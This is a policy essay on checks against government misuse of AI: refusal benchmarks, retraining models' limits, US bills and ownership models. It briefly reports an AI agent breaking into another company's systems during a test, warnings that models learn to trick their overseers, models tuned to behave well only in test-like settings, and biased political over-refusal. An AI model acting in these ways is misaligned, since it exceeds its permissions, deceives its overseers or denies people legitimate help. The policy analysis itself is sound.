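Newer models do better on the test. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* copied the public results on 20 July 2026, when the test covered 20 models and used 103 scenarios that the testers had withheld from developers.

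| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

Meta's two models are at opposite ends of the table, and the two Chinese models are nearly at opposite ends too. The differences therefore seem to come more from how a developer trains each model than from which company or country made it. A developer that can raise the score in one version could also lower it in the next.

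A high score can also mislead, since a model that refused everything would get 100 per cent. Anthropic now uses Hall's test to train its models as well as to evaluate them, according to his newsletter, Free Systems. That may make the models safer, but it also makes the test a weaker guide to how they would behave elsewhere, because the training might change their behaviour only in situations that resemble the test. A model that refuses a stranger's request to plan a coup might still help an official who has a security clearance, gives a plausible reason and asks for a long series of routine tasks.

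Other tests also suggest that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the setting. *AuAu* (2026) reports that 17 models often agreed with authoritarian statements in psychological questionnaires but gave authoritarian answers much less often in realistic tasks. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) used material from more than 2,100 real influence operations by authoritarian states and asked 17 models to help in four ways. Most models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the propaganda more harmful.

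Refusals can also protect a ruler. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They were also especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even for a peaceful rally supporting the government. This resembles Chinese censorship, which allows some criticism but is meant to prevent collective action.

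The problem extends beyond Chinese models. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that models refused 34 per cent of requests for material criticising governments that punish such criticism, compared with 14 per cent of requests for material criticising the governments of freer countries. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models also refuse to help people evade unjust rules or rules set by illegitimate authorities. A government that controlled an AI's training could make it refuse more of these requests and present the refusals as a safety measure.

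### Could the project remove its own limits?

Suppose a president orders the project to train the refusals out of its model. The project holds the weights, and developers already give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or switched off. A law could forbid the retraining, but a project powerful enough to defy the courts could defy that law too. Officials might describe the change as a security measure, since the D.C. Circuit has accepted that a model's built-in restrictions can be a supply chain risk.

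The AI would not be much of an obstacle either. Askell and colleagues want Claude to put human oversight first because its values may be flawed. Claude may refuse to take part in something, but it should not sabotage its overseers or resist retraining. Developers have good reason not to build an AI that could block its own correction, since it would be dangerous if its values were wrong. As a result, whoever controls the training can change the AI's limits.

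Safeguards can still help if they take effect while the project depends on people, and if outsiders can see when somebody removes them. Independent testers could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short code computed from its weights that would no longer match if anyone altered them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only AI agents certified as law-following. Congress could require the government to use these chips. A president who wanted an obedient model would then have to get it certified, tamper with the chips or run it on other computers. Each option would involve engineers who could resign or go to Congress.

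Discovery alone would not stop a president. But a cancelled audit or a mismatched fingerprint could send a public signal, as the South Korean Assembly's vote did in 2024, if the law set the consequences in advance. The law could, for example, end the project's funding and require the armed forces to stop using the model. The signal would have to come while there were still enough soldiers and officials to act on it.

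Congress could start setting limits before any national project exists. It passes defence and intelligence bills every year, and Forethought thinks adding new rules to these is easier than passing a separate law. From January 2027 the Democratic majority will also have a political reason to restrain a Republican president, although he could veto the legislation. Forethought accepts that safeguards may slow the government's adoption of AI, and prefers those that reduce capability only slightly, because a democracy also has to survive competition from abroad.

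Researchers could act without waiting for Congress. Forethought suggests that they pledge individually not to work on certain uses of AI, which would avoid the antitrust problem that an agreement between companies could create. One precedent is the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans helped found in 1945 and which supported civilian control of atomic energy. AI researchers have a lot of bargaining power now, but they will lose most of it once AI can do the retraining without them.

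## Would private development under public regulation be better checked?

Private development under public regulation would probably be better checked than a government project, because a company and a government could each refuse the other. This depends on the regulation's terms and enforcement. A law that let officials command companies without limit would turn them into contractors, and a law that officials never enforced would leave company leaders almost unchecked. Most American proposals in 2026 give the government more power over developers, but few limit how the government uses that power or how it uses AI.

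The alternatives to nationalisation differ mainly in who can say no to whom.

| Arrangement | Who could say no to the developer | Who could say no to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies with voluntary rules | Directors, customers and investors | The companies |
| Private companies under a regulator | The regulator as well | The companies, and courts that review the regulator's orders |
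| Public shares without votes | Nobody new | The companies, perhaps less willingly |
| A public majority of votes | Whoever votes the public's shares | Mostly courts and Congress |
| Open Global Investment | The host government and shareholders | The company, with support from foreign shareholders |
| An international project | Member governments | The other members |

### Restraints inside a company

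A chief executive formally answers to a board of directors, and the board to shareholders. Some founders have largely escaped this oversight. Mark Zuckerberg owns a minority of Meta but controls most of the votes, because his special shares carry ten votes each.

A board with full legal powers can also be forced to reverse its decisions. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The employees' bargaining power protected him from the board that was supposed to supervise him.

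A more recent case involves Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a security scandal, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. If a company's board gives way to the president on who should run it, the company may not be much of a check on him.

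Employees who object can lose their jobs. Hashim and Irwin's (2026) *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* reports that OpenAI fired three people in October, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is one side's account, but worry about safety is common among staff. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes warnings from industry employees that new models are learning to trick the people who oversee them.

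Keeping such a model unreleased protects the public only partly, because the company can still use it, including to build the next one.

### Three bills in Congress

At the end of 2026, the federal government relies mostly on promises from AI companies. In September the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

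Three bills would replace these promises with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | By ordering the developer to suspend or restrict it |
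| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | By refusing to approve its release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking its release or ordering an emergency halt |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, which would address much of what worries employees. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. CAISI, the government's testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

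Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the executive could use its bluntest power almost at once, through emergency orders issued by the Commerce Secretary. If the president signed it in July 2027, the main safety duties would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

The FRONTIER Act shows how a law can limit the regulator too. Trahan introduced it in July with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and has since revised it. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version sets out what would happen if the Commerce Secretary thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk:

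1. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. It would expire after 45 days.
2. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days.
3. Renewing it would take a fresh finding.
4. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.
5. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

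The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 was private and took effect before outsiders could examine the reasons for it. Under the July bill, federal officials could have restricted a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. But they could still have used export controls again by citing a different reason, such as foreigners' access to the model.

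The bill would do little about a government that used AI to monitor its own citizens, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity". And the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, who would decide when to use the power.

The July version would have the largest developers hire their own verifiers, much like the arrangement in Gujarat under which auditors underreported pollution. The government would license the verifiers, and the GAO would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would address the problem more directly.

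A rule can easily miss the case it was meant for. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so it appears to fall outside the bill's scope.

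Two other proposals go further. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to require every AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that a union representative and a public-interest advocate would sit on each board. The charters would give legislators a more direct say than the three main bills do. But if each charter required an act of Congress, the president could veto it.

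Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to ban superintelligence permanently. Their definition includes systems able to dominate humans, for instance by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The announced plan would stop companies from developing such systems. Unless the final text also covered government projects, the state could become the only body allowed to build systems that the sponsors consider too dangerous.

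None of these proposals will pass easily. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. The Democrats will need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and only one Republican is sponsoring the SAFE AI Act.

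### State laws

States have moved faster than Congress. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new requirements, Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and how companies report risks internally.

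State regulators have one great advantage over federal ones, since the president cannot dismiss them. But state laws mostly require companies to disclose and document risks, and do not provide for a national halt. State regulators also cannot control what federal agencies do with a model after buying it.

The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, believes a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is probably right, because a federal law can override state law but an executive order normally cannot do so alone.

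Political pressure can work without legal authority, though. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on AI transparency. The bill, by Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one.

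Congress could either override stricter state AI laws or preserve them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties in the areas that the California, New York and Illinois laws cover. In November Trahan proposed to let states keep stricter rules, and none of the three main bills would now override them. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If the Act works that way, stricter state laws would still apply even if a future federal regulator stopped enforcing it.

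### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei wants Congress to regulate his own company. On 30 November 2026 he proposed five elements for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access".
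- Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before they made their models more capable.

He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and called again for a ban.

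Evaluators inside companies are the most important part of the plan on the test of who can say no. They could see models the company had not disclosed, and would not depend on what managers chose to show them. But people who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their outlook. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant.

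Axios reported in December that David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for a regulator serving the industry it should control. Amodei acknowledged in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that critics had accused Anthropic of this before.

Sacks's charge could mean that large companies want rules too expensive for small rivals. The heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that have revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI, so start-ups would escape them. Amodei's waiting period is more open to the objection. If every developer had to wait the same length of time after each model, the leading companies, including Anthropic, would tend to stay ahead.

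Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it, and there is better evidence for this. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it already was. Amodei's stricter proposals came about six weeks later. The change of mind may be sincere, but its speed suggests that the company could also reverse it.

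Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticises Amodei from the opposite side to Sacks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that this makes other companies race as well. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to government control in general. He has long argued that developers should not need permission to innovate, and that courts, existing laws and industry standards can deal with harms as they appear. He thinks licensing protects established companies, and that the surveillance needed to control AI everywhere could threaten freedom more than AI does. His objection applies even more strongly to nationalisation, which would replace many decisions with one. But his argument is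 strongest for harms that people can notice and repair, whereas a court cannot recall stolen model weights and may not be able to undo a coup.

### Public shares

Some people would rather have the public own part of the companies than regulate them. Sanders's plan would give half of the companies' stock to a public fund, while a reported plan for OpenAI would give the government only about 5 per cent. Trump has welcomed the general idea of the public owning shares.

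Shares without votes give the public money but no power to block decisions. Even voting shares may give it less power than their number suggests, because other shares can carry more votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The public fund owns 50 and other investors own 40, and these shares carry one vote each. The founders own the other 10, which carry ten votes each. The founders then have 100 of the 190 votes and can outvote everyone else, although the public owns half the company. If every share carried one vote, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority.

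That power would belong to whoever voted the fund's shares. If the president could appoint and dismiss those people, he would gain much of the control that nationalisation would bring. A company under such a fund could hardly have refused the Pentagon as Anthropic did. If the fund's managers were independent, the president would have less control, but he might cite *Trump v. Slaughter* to claim a right to dismiss them.

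Norway's sovereign wealth fund is an example of public ownership without control. It invests the country's oil revenue in thousands of foreign companies and may not own more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in a listed company. An American AI fund with a similar limit could share the profits widely while leaving regulators to restrain the companies. But the government would still have a financial reason to regulate lightly.

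### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments in many countries buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and make it harder for itself to expropriate the owners. Bostrom calls the model imperfect but thinks it is more practical than a new international organisation, because stock markets and company law already exist.

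The company and the host government could each block the other. Officials could stop an unsafe model because the company would have to obey the host country's laws, and the company could refuse to help officials misuse the model because the government would not own it. The company's owners would include foreign pension funds and governments with money to lose if a president tried to seize it, and those governments could retaliate.

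But the host government would have the soldiers, and the data centres would probably be on its territory. Foreign ownership might even help the government, because officials would have a better argument for using IEEPA's emergency powers over foreign property.

The number of companies also matters. If only one company built AGI, its refusals would carry more weight than Anthropic's did, but its leaders would be much harder to restrain. Scattered foreign shareholders would struggle to organise against them, and poor countries would have little influence because one per cent of a trillion-dollar company costs $10 billion.

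Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, which let the public buy its shares and moved it a little closer to Bostrom's model. Bostrom also wants protections against expropriation and stronger corporate governance, which would still require new rules.

### An international project

An international project would let governments restrain one another. The philosopher William MacAskill, of Forethought, argues that this matters because the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. If AI speeds up AI research enough, the leading project could get so far ahead that it decided what every other organisation could do, even if its founders meant only to build useful technology. The project's designers should therefore ask whether they would accept its rules as rules for governing the world. The same question applies to a national project or a company.

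One precedent is Intelsat, which 11 countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they invested. The United States led in satellite technology and began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but the permanent agreement of 1971 capped each member's share at 40 per cent. The United States accepted less control in return for partners, money and a worldwide market.

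Voting rules would determine who could block a decision. Suppose the United States had 52 per cent of the votes in an AGI project and its allies had 48. If decisions needed a simple majority, the United States could make them alone. If they needed two thirds, each side would have a veto, because the United States would need the support of allies with at least another 15 per cent of the votes, and the allies could pass nothing without the United States.

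A vote would not stop soldiers from entering a data centre. To make the veto harder to ignore, the members could encrypt the model's weights and each hold part of the key, so nobody could load the model without several governments' consent. This would help only if no member had kept an unencrypted copy.

Foreign governments would also be better at protecting themselves than at protecting Americans. Britain or Japan would have strong reasons to object if the United States used the project's AI against them. They might care less if a president used it against domestic opponents, especially if they wanted the freedom to do the same at home. An international project would therefore still need each member's courts and legislature to control how that member used its share of the technology.

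### How long can governments wait?

Governments could try the mildest arrangement first and move to a stricter one if it failed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that this option may disappear. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates several as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks governments could reverse a loss of control caused by company lobbying, though he expects AI companies to gain political power and perhaps to use their own models to influence public opinion.

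Barnett argues that governments should be able to stop a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone trains it, because a finished model is harder to control. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor in large data centres. The finished model can run on a few chips. Its weights may take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

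Better training methods keep making AI development harder for inspectors to detect. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, developers could train an equally capable one on about 410 chips after five years at the slower rate (100,000 ÷ 3⁵), or about 28 after two years at the faster rate (100,000 ÷ 60²). Inspectors could easily miss as few as 28 chips.

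As training became more efficient, a law with a fixed compute threshold would gradually stop covering dangerous models. The July FRONTIER Act would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could raise that number but, according to the summary, not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to do so. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei pointed out that Congress may take several years to act, and AI can change completely in that time.

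Barnett wants governments to start now with measures that do not halt AI development. They would track existing chips, require new ones to confirm their location in order to work, and keep chip production in a few countries. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and accidents, and inspectors might work permanently at their sites. The United States and China would also begin sharing information, because neither is likely to restrain itself for long if it thinks the other is continuing.

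He admits that nobody can say where the point of no return is. That is a reason for caution, but it also means his argument could justify almost any precaution at almost any time. The measures he recommends are a small burden compared with the harm he fears, so the argument is strong enough to support them, even for someone who doubts that governments will ever need to stop AI development.

The greater difficulty is the political risk that a government would misuse the monitoring system, which none of Barnett's 15 pathways covers. Officials who could track every advanced chip and decide whether it could run could also cut off a company that refused an unlawful order. A law creating such a system would need to say who could disable chips and for how long, and let a judge examine the reasons before the company lost the use of its chips.
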